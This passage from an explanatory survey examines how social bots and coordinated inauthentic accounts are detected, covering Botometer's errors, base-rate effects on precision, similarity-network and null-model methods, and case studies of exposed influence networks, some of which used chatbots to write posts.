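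Over the three months, the daily scores of some accounts also moved back and forth across the cut-off. This happened to 27% of the self-declared bots and 7% of the German politicians, but only 0.6% of the American ones. A study that collects its scores on a single day can therefore be hard to replicate.

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a study that had reported that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same cut-off in May 2019, they got 51.8%. They then checked 109 of the supposed bots, taking every 2,500th account on the list, and found that none was a bot. More than a fifth of these accounts had tweeted only once, which was enough to give a new account a very high bot score.

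Their other case was a study of tweets about vaccines that had counted 197,971 accounts as bots. They sampled 132, of which 11 no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, they judged 116 to be human-run with no sign of automation, and the other five to be harmless. Even if all 11 missing accounts were bots that Twitter had removed, only 16 of the 132 would have been automated. The humans included a trauma surgeon, several paediatricians and a former director at the World Health Organization.

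### The replies

Botometer's makers responded that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians above the cut-off by hand. One had linked her Facebook account so that her posts also appeared on Twitter, and most of the others had been inactive. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that version 4 performs better and deals with some of their criticism, but think that it still lacks training data for other languages and remains vulnerable to drift.

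The groups behind Botometer and Digital DNA, a method that matches sequences of actions, replied jointly in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. In it, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) concede that the field suffers from "widespread biases, hyped results, and misconceptions". In the journal version, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2025) aim to refute fallacious arguments by both supporters and opponents of the research. Their reply also confirmed that the "earthquake" accounts came from disaster research, though from a different project than Hays and colleagues had first guessed.

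Like Botometer's makers, its critics Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend checking a sample by hand, and they still think the tool can be useful. Gallwitz and Kreil write that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. But they inspected only accounts that Botometer had flagged, so they can't say much about the bots it missed. If its labels are right, the cresci-2017 dataset contains a counterexample, a group of accounts that promoted a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election. Gallwitz and Kreil's evidence against unchecked bot counts is much stronger.

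### Detectors trained on lists of known trolls

Many troll detectors start from a seed list, a published list of known malicious accounts. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023) surveyed 248 papers on detecting misinformation, about 40 of which dealt with individual accounts. The troll and bot detectors it reviewed all relied on such lists. The lists came from long manual investigations, often using information that platforms and governments never published, so the detectors depend on the slow human work they are supposed to replace.

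The survey also found the definitions circular, because they define a troll as an account that behaves like a troll or interacts with known trolls. Every detector that used a seed list reported accuracy above 80%, but this measures how well it finds accounts like those on the list. Accounts from a troll operation that works differently will not resemble them, and a tenth of the papers acknowledge that their methods can't detect new kinds of behaviour.

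TrollMagnifier, which Saeed and colleagues published in 2022, looks for Reddit accounts that behave like a set of Russian trolls that Reddit had identified. Xiao and Mayer reproduced its published results using code and data from its developers. They found that the detector used only six features, all of them counts of an account's interactions with known trolls or overlaps with their posts. These include the number of comments on posts that trolls had started and the number of direct replies to trolls.

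The data had no timestamps, so the detector could not check whether accounts had acted at the same time, although the original paper had strongly implied that the detector found coordination. Only one feature, the number of comments an account had made on posts where trolls also commented, consistently gave an accuracy above 0.6. Most of the others did no better than guessing. An ordinary user who comments a lot in the same forums as the trolls would also have a high count. Because the account names had been removed from the data, Xiao and Mayer could not look at the flagged accounts to see how many were users of this kind.

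### When bots are rare

Even if a detector kept its accuracy on new data, many of the accounts it flagged would belong to humans if bots were rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 2% of them are bots. A detector that catches 90% of bots and flags 5% of humans has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%. It flags 18,000 of the 20,000 bots and 49,000 of the 980,000 humans. Its precision is 18,000 ÷ 67,000, or 27%, so nearly three in four flagged accounts belong to humans.

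The general formula is

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

where b is the base rate of bots, r is the share of bots that the detector catches and f is the share of humans that it wrongly flags. The table changes one or two of these at a time.

| Bots among accounts (b) | Bots caught (r) | Humans wrongly flagged (f) | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
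| 2% | 90% | 0.5% | 18,000 | 4,900 | 79% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 10,000 | 4,900 | 67% |
| 15% | 90% | 5% | 135,000 | 42,500 | 76% |

Precision rises to 79% if only 0.5% of humans are wrongly flagged. This is usually done by raising the cut-off, which also catches fewer bots, as in the third row. The fourth row uses the 15% base rate that Botometer assumes for its CAP estimates. Gallwitz and Kreil report that this figure came from an earlier version of Botometer and that nobody had checked it by hand. The true share of bots is disputed. Twitter put it at under 5% of its monetisable users, while Elon Musk claimed it was far higher when he was negotiating to buy the company.

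The same errors distort studies that count bots. In the first row, a researcher who counted the flagged accounts would report that 6.7% of accounts are bots, more than three times the true share. Gallwitz and Kreil call such estimates circular, because choosing a cut-off amounts to assuming how many bots there are. Researchers can correct for these errors by measuring r and f on a hand-checked sample of their own accounts. The flagged share s equals r·b + f·(1 − b), so the true share is b = (s − f) / (r − f), which here gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. Error rates from another dataset aren't suitable, because they vary too much between datasets.

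### What wrong flags do

The effect on the people behind the 49,000 wrongly flagged accounts depends on who uses the flag. Bot Sentinel, a public detection service, offers a browser extension and an easy way to block accounts it classifies as bots, so a wrongly flagged person can lose part of their audience. A researcher who removes suspected bots before analysing a debate unknowingly removes these people's opinions too. Hays and colleagues warn that this can bias the results if whatever triggers the flag is related to the topic of the study.

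Bot detectors wrongly flag some kinds of users more than others. In the German and vaccine samples, the wrongly flagged accounts included newcomers, people who rarely post, and people who share posts from other apps. A platform that suspended accounts based only on the bot score would harm these users most, and would miss any bots that resemble ordinary users.

A misinformation classifier that takes a bot detector's score as an input inherits the detector's errors. Suppose every account in the example posts once, and 30% of the bots' posts and 10% of the humans' posts are false. Then 15% of the posts from flagged accounts are false when the detector wrongly flags 5% of humans, compared with 26% when it wrongly flags 0.5%.

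Training can partly correct for an unreliable bot score by giving it a small weight. But the weight will be too large if the detector is more accurate on the accounts in the training data than on later ones, which the transfer tests suggest is common. In a debate about vaccines, the misinformation classifier would then rate posts from the surgeon and the paediatricians as more likely to be false because Botometer had mistaken them for bots.

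## How coordinated accounts are found

A detector that scores accounts one at a time can miss a group whose members each look ordinary. If one person runs 50 accounts and has each of them repost the same ten obscure messages, no single account does anything strange, but 50 strangers would be very unlikely to choose the same ten. Researchers look for such groups by comparing accounts with one another, which requires no labelled examples. Digital DNA, for example, compares accounts' sequences of actions.

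### The standard procedure

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the procedure that many later studies follow. They assume that genuine users act more or less independently, and they treat surprising similarity as evidence of coordination. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a behaviour to compare, such as sharing links, using hashtags, reposting or posting images.
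2. Drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
3. Make a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, and count how often each account shared each item.
4. Multiply each count by a weight that is larger for rarer items. This weighting is known as TF-IDF.
5. Compute the similarity of every pair of accounts.
6. Link the most similar pairs, discard the other links, and read off the groups of accounts that remain connected.

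The result is a similarity network. A link in it doesn't mean that two accounts follow each other or have ever interacted.

A common weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. For two accounts with weighted counts x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, …, it is

s = Σ xⱼyⱼ / (√Σ xⱼ² · √Σ yⱼ²)

It is 1 if two accounts shared the same items in the same proportions and 0 if they had no weighted item in common.

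Suppose five accounts shared five links as follows.

| Account | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight, ln(5/n) | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 |

All five accounts shared link 1, so it has a weight of zero. Of the remaining links, A shared two and B shared three, including both of A's, so their similarity is 2 / (√2 · √3) = 0.82. For C and D it is 1 / (√2 · 1) = 0.71, and for B and C it is 1 / (√3 · √2) = 0.41. E has no similarity to any other account. Without the weights, D and E would also score 0.71, only because both shared link 1.

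The groups depend on the cut-off. At 0.5, the procedure finds two pairs, A with B and C with D. At 0.4, B and C are also connected, so all four accounts form one group, although A and D have only link 1 in common.

The score for C and D is also misleading. They had one rare link in common, but because D shared nothing else of any weight, that match gave them a score close to that of A and B. If C and D had each shared ten such links, with one in common, they would have scored 0.10. Pacheco and colleagues therefore excluded accounts with few posts. In a study of messages about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in Syria, they excluded accounts with fewer than ten reposts.

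They applied the procedure to five sets of Twitter data, looking for a different behaviour in each. Among accounts that posted pictures about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they found 315 in three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. They also searched for accounts that took over one another's handles, and found 23 that had used the same handle within five days. They had bot scores for three of the five studies, and in two of those, most of the coordinated accounts scored like humans, so a bot detector would have missed them.

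### Testing the cut-offs

Researchers in early studies set cut-offs by judgement because they had no list of coordinated accounts to check against. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) tested those cut-offs on accounts that Twitter had attributed to state-backed campaigns. These accounts came from six countries or groups of countries and had posted 49 million tweets. The team compared them with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time, then searched for the cut-offs that worked best.

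| Behaviour | AUC with earlier cut-off | AUC with best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting the same accounts within seconds | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Reposting the same posts | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Sharing the same links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Using the same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Posting similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The earlier cut-offs did little better than guessing. The best ones are hard to use because finding them requires labels, which an investigator of a new campaign lacks.

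Luceri and colleagues ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, a measure of their position in the network. An account scores high if it resembles many accounts that themselves resemble many others. One very similar partner is not enough, so a pair like C and D would no longer stand out in a large network. Ranking accounts this way raised precision by 0.42 on average, while recall stayed about the same.

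They also found that campaigns differ in what their accounts have in common. The network of shared links included 77% of the Chinese accounts and 44% of the Cuban ones, while the network of shared reposts included 58% of the Chinese accounts and 94% of the Cuban ones. A combined network, which links two accounts if any of the five behaviours links them, included between 84% and 97% of each campaign's accounts. Ranking accounts by centrality in that network gave an average AUC of about 0.83.

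Where labels exist, a classifier can learn from the network. Luceri and colleagues ran short random walks from each account along the network's links and used them to summarise the account's position as 128 numbers. A random forest trained on these numbers had an average AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.96. With all countries pooled, its precision was 0.95 and it found 70% of the campaign accounts.

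These results may partly reflect how much the accounts posted. The Chinese campaign accounts had about 2,700 tweets each in the data, while the ordinary users in the comparison had about 46. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could place ordinary users in separate networks for reasons unrelated to coordination. They also note that Twitter never explained how it identified the campaign accounts. If Twitter relied partly on similar behaviour, testing a similarity-based method against its labels is partly circular.

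### How much similarity chance would produce

*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) addresses the effect of activity on similarity. Two very active accounts will share many popular items by chance, so a level of similarity that would be unusual for less active accounts may be normal for them. The null model estimates how similar a pair would be if the accounts had picked their items at random.

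The idea is to write out one row for every time an account used an item, with the accounts in one column and the items in the other, and then shuffle the items. Each account keeps its number of posts and each item its popularity, but the pairing of accounts with items becomes random. Full shuffling takes too much computation, so Silva and colleagues approximate it by drawing items at random from the list. For each combination of activity levels they make 100,000 draws and compute

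p = (1 + β) / (1 + 100,000)

where β is the number of random similarities at least as high as the real one. If 199 of the random similarities are that high, p is 0.002.

In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair, which was less similar than most random pairs with the same activity. The median similarity of random pairs rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to over 0.9 for accounts with 500. A single cut-off for all pairs would therefore have wrongly flagged many active accounts.

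A low p-value for one pair of accounts is weak evidence of coordination. In a sample of about 800,000 linked pairs, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01, which is no more than chance would produce. Silva and colleagues therefore combine evidence across behaviours and partners. For each pair, they compute separate p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, then multiply them. A pair with 0.05 for reposts, 0.04 for hashtags and 1 for links gets 0.002. They then multiply the results for all of an account's partners to get its final score. Because the behaviours and the partners are not independent, this score is not a true probability and is used only to rank accounts.

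One study tested eight ways of combining p-values on nine campaigns that platforms had attributed to state actors. Multiplying at both stages worked best, with a mean AUC of about 0.75, but the results varied greatly.

| Campaign | Campaign accounts scored | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 of 578 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 of 503 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 227 of 786 | 0.93 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2,822 of 3,658 | 0.88 |
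| Iran 3 | 173 of 210 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 of 699 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 227 of 2,519 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 313 of 660 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 of 209 | 0.34 |

For Iran 6, the method ranked ordinary users as more suspicious than the campaign's accounts. This may be because the null model ignores topics and communities, so people with the same interests look coordinated. The table also leaves out about half of the campaign accounts, because the method only scores accounts that have used at least ten different items, each shared by at least ten accounts. None of the accounts A to E would qualify. Silva and colleagues did not run older methods on the same data, so their results don't show that the null model detects more campaigns than those methods do.

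### Timing and separate layers

The null model doesn't use timing, but many other methods count a match only if two accounts did the same thing within a set time. An early study of the White Helmets linked accounts that retweeted a post within ten seconds of its publication, according to *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021). Other studies have used windows of a day or a week.

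Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, linked accounts that had reposted the same post within a time window, testing windows from ten seconds to one day on 14 known campaigns. They then grouped the linked accounts and checked how many in each group belonged to the campaign. Groups found in short windows often consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts. Short windows worked for campaigns whose accounts acted in close succession, such as one from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, where over 80% of windows contained a group made up mostly of campaign accounts. For an Armenian campaign and one of two from Venezuela, short windows almost never contained such a group. Longer windows revealed slower campaigns but added more ordinary users who had reposted the same popular content.

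Fixed windows can also separate two actions a few seconds apart if a boundary falls between them. Panayiotou and colleagues found that overlapping windows, which should solve this, made little difference. Their procedure already merged each window with the next, which may have removed most of the problem.

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replaced the window with a weight that shrinks as the gap grows. Each time two accounts share the same item, their link gains

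e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

where Δt is the time between the two actions, n is the number of accounts that shared the item, and β sets how fast the weight fades. With β at 0.1 per minute and 11 accounts sharing a link, two accounts that posted it five minutes apart gain 0.061. If they posted it an hour apart, they gain 0.00025. The method selects the β that divides the network most clearly into groups, so it needs no labels for this step.

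The method also keeps a separate network layer for each behaviour, because a day's delay may mean something different for a hashtag than for a repost. Another reason is that a group could hide by performing many irrelevant actions of one kind, which would obscure the relevant ones in a merged network. The grouping program then looks for accounts that cluster together across the layers.

Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 variants of old and new methods on 26 labelled datasets. Their own method had the best average rank on a version of precision they designed to reward large, accurate groups. Averaged over all six measures, it came second to a simpler method that links accounts for mentioning the same users at about the same time. The method that linked accounts for reposting the same posts, with timing no finer than a week, came last.

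### The Israel–Hamas war on X

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the standard procedure to an ongoing conflict and then checked what the coordinated accounts had posted. They used 4.5 million tweets by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all posted between 7 October and 15 December 2023. They measured similarity between users in five ways, by the accounts they retweeted and by the hashtags, links, words and images they posted.

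After Elmas and colleagues removed rare items and inactive accounts, 49,333 accounts had some similarity to at least one other. Those accounts form 1.2 billion possible pairs, so even a one-in-a-million coincidence would link about 1,200 pairs. The researchers kept only the strongest 0.001% of links and ignored groups of fewer than six accounts, which left 542 accounts in 11 groups, or 1.1% of the 49,333. All the remaining links came from retweeting the same accounts or using the same words.

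To see whether the groups spread misleading claims, the researchers had GPT-5.2 check the 191 posts that at least five accounts in the same group had retweeted. It marked 12 as misleading, and one of the researchers confirmed all 12 against outside fact-checks.

| Group | What its accounts did | Misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Khamenei | Retweeted accounts linked to Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time | 6 |
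| Ceasefire appeal | Pasted a text from a Quaker lobbying organisation | 0 |
| SoftWarNews | Retweeted an anonymous Indonesian-language news account | 1 |
| Ahmadiyya | Retweeted accounts of the Ahmadiyya Muslim community | 0 |
| Critics of Iran | Retweeted security commentators opposed to Iran's government | 0 |
| Hizb ut-Tahrir | Retweeted accounts affiliated with this Islamist movement | 0 |
| Tanzeem-e-Islami | Retweeted a Pakistani religious organisation | 0 |
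| DFRAC | Retweeted an Indian fact-checking organisation | 5 |
| Starlink appeal | Pasted a request for satellite internet in Gaza | 0 |
| Hospital claim | Pasted a claim that Israel had deleted evidence about a hospital explosion | 0 |
| US right | Retweeted right-wing commentators and politicians | 0 |

The six posts in the Khamenei group blamed Israel for the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital or treated deleted Israeli posts as proof that it was responsible. Independent investigators dispute Israel's responsibility. The SoftWarNews post claimed that a kidnapped woman, Shani Louk, was alive in a Gaza hospital, but she had been killed. The five posts in the DFRAC group claimed that Al Jazeera had staged footage of dead bodies, but the video came from a 2013 student protest in Egypt. "Misleading" here includes contested claims as well as false ones.

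The true count could be higher. The hospital group scores zero only because its accounts pasted their claim instead of retweeting it, so their posts never entered the sample of 191. The researchers also don't report manually checking the 179 posts that GPT-5.2 passed.

A classifier that treated coordination as a sign of falsehood would have rated all 191 posts as more likely to be false in order to catch 12. The study can't show whether coordinated accounts spread more falsehoods than other accounts, because the researchers rated only posts from the groups. Hostile language was no better as a sign of falsehood. The Hizb ut-Tahrir group was the most toxic and had no misleading posts, while the DFRAC group was less toxic than ordinary users.

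The researchers also simulated removing accounts. Removing the 30 most frequent retweeters of the 12 misleading posts eliminated 37% of the groups' retweets of those posts and left five of the posts with no coordinated retweets. Removing the 30 most frequent retweeters of the full set of 191 posts eliminated far fewer of those retweets and did not fully suppress any misleading post. A platform would have to know which posts were misleading before it could choose the right accounts to remove.

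### Coordination without deceit

Many groups coordinate openly. The accounts that pasted the Quaker text were sharing an appeal that the organisation had published under its own name. Elmas and colleagues think the Ahmadiyya, Tanzeem-e-Islami and Starlink groups also look like open organising. They find the Khamenei, SoftWarNews, Hizb ut-Tahrir and DFRAC groups more suspicious, but say they cannot prove deceit in any of them.

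All three groups with misleading posts are among the four suspicious ones. This may not show that inauthentic groups spread more falsehoods, because DFRAC was judged suspicious partly for its misleading posts.

Campaigners who coordinate openly can also make inaccurate claims. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found in one day's tweets about the 2018 US elections had 404 accounts, all using the same app to post calls for stricter gun control. Some of the claims in those tweets didn't match the records of the Gun Violence Archive, a non-profit that counts shootings.

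*Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) found some coordination in every community it examined in tweets about the election. The most coordinated communities were small groups of activists and political opponents, not supporters of the main parties. Fan clubs would produce the same kind of network, as would a newspaper whose regional accounts all post the same headline.

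Detection methods can flag accounts that are not coordinated. The "share" buttons on news websites fill in the same text for every reader, and *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020) warns that readers of a popular site may share an article within seconds of one another and so look like a coordinated group. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) describes a classifier, trained on networks of this kind, whose precision dropped sharply when it had to tell state campaigns from the activity of legitimate communities. Some of its false alarms came from ordinary users reacting to the same news event.

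Researchers have been much better at finding coordination than at telling harmful groups from harmless ones (*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, 2025).

### Separating harmful groups from harmless ones

One proposed remedy is to measure how coordinated a group is and then examine what it posts. Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues (2021) did this for the 2019 British election in *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*. They built a similarity network of the 10,782 accounts that had retweeted most and raised the similarity cut-off step by step. Each account's coordination score was the cut-off at which it dropped out of the network, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This avoids dividing accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated at an arbitrary point.

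A second program estimated how much propaganda each account's tweets and shared articles contained. By combining this estimate with the measure of coordination, the researchers could distinguish a highly coordinated political community that spread a lot of propaganda from a community of activists protesting for women's rights, which they considered harmless.

The propaganda program also has weaknesses. Its developers trained it on articles from 94 propagandistic and 10 other news sources. It relies on features such as word choice, sentiment and readability, so it measures how a text is written, which an operator can change, and doesn't check whether the claims are true.

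Malkamäki and colleagues suggest asking whether a group discloses who is behind it. Satire and openly partisan campaigns usually do, and a group that conceals this is more likely to be manipulative. Software can't easily apply this test, because it would have to detect that the cues users need to tell who is responsible are missing.

For that reason, most of these methods end with a person reading the posts. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting every suspicious group by hand, and Iannucci and colleagues say that only a human analyst can distinguish a malicious campaign from a grassroots one. A strict cut-off makes this practical by leaving fewer groups to examine (Elmas and colleagues had only 11), but it also misses smaller and looser groups. Reviewers also have to allow for people with good reason to hide their names. Malkamäki and colleagues give the example of activists under a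 totalitarian government, and point out that anonymity becomes misrepresentation only when people pretend to be someone else.

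## Exposed networks and how much falsehood they spread

Bot scores and similarity networks identify suspected accounts. Showing that these accounts are inauthentic requires finding out who runs them, which public posts rarely reveal. Most well-known exposures relied on records outsiders can't see, such as advertising payments or the prompts an operator typed into a chatbot.

### How investigators found the networks

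The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that paid staff to pose as Americans on social media. In 2017 Facebook searched its advertising records for buyers connected to Russia and found about 470 fake accounts and pages. It shared most of them with Twitter, which found 22 matching accounts and then 179 more linked to those. After further searches, Twitter gave Congress a list of 2,752 accounts, which became public in November 2017. By January 2018 the list had grown to 3,814, but only the companies could see the data that tied the accounts together.

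Researchers have since used these lists to train many troll detectors, so it matters what the accounts posted. Twitter told Congress that the 2,752 accounts had posted about 131,000 tweets between 1 September and 15 November 2016. Only about 9% of the tweets concerned the election, and software had posted just under half. One account posed as the Republican Party of Tennessee. The US public radio network NPR reported in 2018 that 48 others had posed as local newspapers and published real local news, apparently to build an audience for later use. A detector trained on the agency's accounts therefore learns from both bots and trolls, some of whom were posting true stories.

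Accidental posts exposed the fox8 network, named after one of the websites it promoted. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, two of Botometer's developers, searched Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request, and found accounts that had posted these refusals by mistake. Several promoted the same few websites, and Yang and Menczer followed that pattern to identify 1,140 accounts. According to the summary in the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), the accounts posted stolen images and text from ChatGPT, and replied to and retweeted one another. They promoted dubious cryptocurrency and news websites and spread harmful comments. Classifiers built to recognise machine-written text could not tell the accounts from humans, but their coordination distinguished them from other users.

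The fox8 evidence was public, so anyone with access to Twitter's data could have run the same search. But the search could only find operators who had not filtered out the refusals.

In July 2024, the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had used legal powers to search 968 accounts on X that belonged to another network. It said that the Russian state broadcaster RT had developed the network and that Russia's Federal Security Service had operated it. The operators used AI to create the profiles, many of which claimed to belong to Americans. They had registered accounts with email addresses at two internet domains they controlled, which the department seized. X does not publish users' email addresses, so outside researchers could not have traced the accounts this way. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies then published details of the network's software to help platforms and researchers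 recognise it, and X suspended the remaining accounts.

The accounts promoted the Russian government's positions, partly by posting videos of Vladimir Putin defending the war in Ukraine. Such posts are hard for a misinformation classifier to handle because the video is genuine, the claims in it may be false, and the person who appears to have shared it does not exist.

X made the largest of these announcements on 27 August 2026, saying it had found about 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts", of which about 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. These accounts argued that data centres raise household electricity bills, strain the grid and make ordinary families subsidise rich companies. X called this a legitimate debate, and Craig Hale points out in TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) that real data support many of the underlying concerns.

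X did not say who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people saw the posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, so the public cannot estimate how much of the network's output was false. The part X described was mostly arguments that many real Americans also make.

OpenAI has different evidence about such operations because it can read what their staff ask ChatGPT to write. In an earlier case that Hale describes, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that it had banned a group of probably Chinese accounts that were also producing material against American data centres. Their users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, often asked for answers in English, and hid their location to get around the restrictions on mainland China.

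In October 2026 OpenAI reported two operations that depended much less on social media accounts. The cybersecurity news site The Record described them in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America as a front, with local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to forge documents that they passed off as leaks, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media appear to have attracted little attention.

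A bot detector would have been of little use against the most successful parts of these operations, because the research centre's staff were real people and readers who shared an article by an invented journalist used their own accounts. The comments would have been easier to catch, but they had the least effect.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Some investigators look for networks that stop posting all at once. The Forward, an American Jewish news outlet, reported on a group of fake accounts that promoted Iran in British political debates. The accounts reposted, liked and replied in staggered waves, which made them look like separate users. Cyabra, a company that sells detection software, said their scale and uniformity became clear only when thousands of them went silent for 16 days. Its chief executive called the blackout a definitive sign of central control.

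An outage that cuts off a country silences everyone who posts from there, including people who have never heard of one another. Accounts going silent together is good evidence that they depend on the same infrastructure, but showing that one organisation runs them requires other evidence, such as Cyabra's analysis of language and engagement.

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three Russian data centres belonging to Yandex, the company behind Russia's best-known search engine. Within a day of the third strike, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet in communities supporting the German party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK, though this may never have happened. Six of the most shared posts together drew 6.3 million views. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, also said that the strikes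 had reduced the number of pro-Kremlin bots, but many technology researchers disputed this (Allnutt 2026, *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*).

John Kelly, founder of the network-analysis company Graphika, checked the claims in its report *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* (2026). The chart people cited most often was a genuine one from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, and showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. But most of that traffic comes from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, and the chart doesn't count social media accounts. One version, with 674,000 views, placed Reform UK's logo beside the chart and said that the party's traffic had collapsed.

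Kelly then counted posts in communities that Graphika had been tracking since before the strikes.

| AfD-related communities | Sunday 4 October | Sunday 11 October |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 42,040 | 40,365 |
| Accounts that posted | 1,037 | 1,022 |

Posts fell by 4%, well within the usual range, as the Sunday count had risen or fallen by as much as 38% over the previous 11 weeks. None of the communities named in the claims had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. These accounts averaged about 40 posts each that Sunday, more than the average bot in Katyal's collection posts in a day, so readers could easily have taken many of them for bots.

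A viral chart from Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, showed AfD activity dropping by 30% and then 56%, but gave no platform or source. The French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim the next day.

Other evidence is mixed. The monitoring company LetsData found that Russia-linked bot networks kept their usual weekly rhythm after the strikes (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One of those networks had switched from spreading fake versions of the German newspaper *Die Welt* to promoting a fake site of the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. In November, however, the Ukrainian group CAT-UA found that pro-Kremlin messaging on three of the five topics it tracked had fallen on 8 and 11 October, when strikes halted two of the data centres (Vivdych, 2026, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*).

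CAT-UA's result could be a real effect, since Graphika also saw its clearest declines in Russian-speaking spaces, outside the Western communities that the viral posts described. But the result could easily be chance. If each topic were as likely to rise as to fall on any day, independently of the others, three or more of the five would fall on both dates about one time in ten. Messaging on related topics tends to rise and fall together, which makes this more likely.

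### What outsiders can still check

Kelly could test the claim because Graphika had already been counting those communities for weeks. A researcher who began collecting data after the rumour started would have had no earlier data for comparison. Until 2023 many university teams collected tweets continuously through Twitter's free data service. X has since ended free access and restricted how researchers may use the data (Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn, 2026, *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*).

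In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026), Renée DiResta, a researcher of online propaganda, traces much of the apparent confirmation that Russian bots had gone silent to people's impressions that social media had become more pleasant. Such impressions are hard to refute when few people have the data to measure what changed. X could have settled part of the question by counting how many accounts in each community normally logged in from Russia and how many of those had stopped. Outside researchers can't do this, because login records are private.

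Platforms used to share much more with researchers. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes how this worked before X's August announcement. Platforms decided which accounts to remove, often using IP addresses, login patterns and device information, and then frequently gave researchers the removed posts. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of such material between 2019 and 2024. Its researchers sometimes found further evidence for a platform's conclusion about who was responsible, and sometimes did not.

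These releases also let outsiders measure whether anyone had paid attention. On 26 October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three of which its staff had connected to China and three to Iran. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had received no likes. Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for the 200,000 accounts that X announced in 2026 unless X releases their posts. DiResta regrets the loss of a programme she helped to run, but the midterm figures illustrate her point without relying on her judgement.

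Outsiders still find some networks from public posts. In May 2026 a project called Bot Blocker identified a group of accounts on X that Russian operators had apparently built to influence Armenia's parliamentary election. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reported the finding, citing the Russian investigative site Agentstvo. Bot Blocker's researchers said that Russian operators normally reuse existing accounts, and that this was only the second time since 2023 that they had seen a separate network built for a single foreign political event. Recognising such an exception takes years of continuous records.

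In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access to public data that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. Login and device records remain much harder to obtain than public posts.

The loss of this material leaves developers of misinformation classifiers with fewer recent lists of confirmed inauthentic accounts, so detectors keep learning from old Twitter operations. The lists they do have are also a biased sample, because they contain networks that left a trail, such as accounts with emails on a shared domain, and omit those whose operators avoided such mistakes.

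### Two studies from 2018

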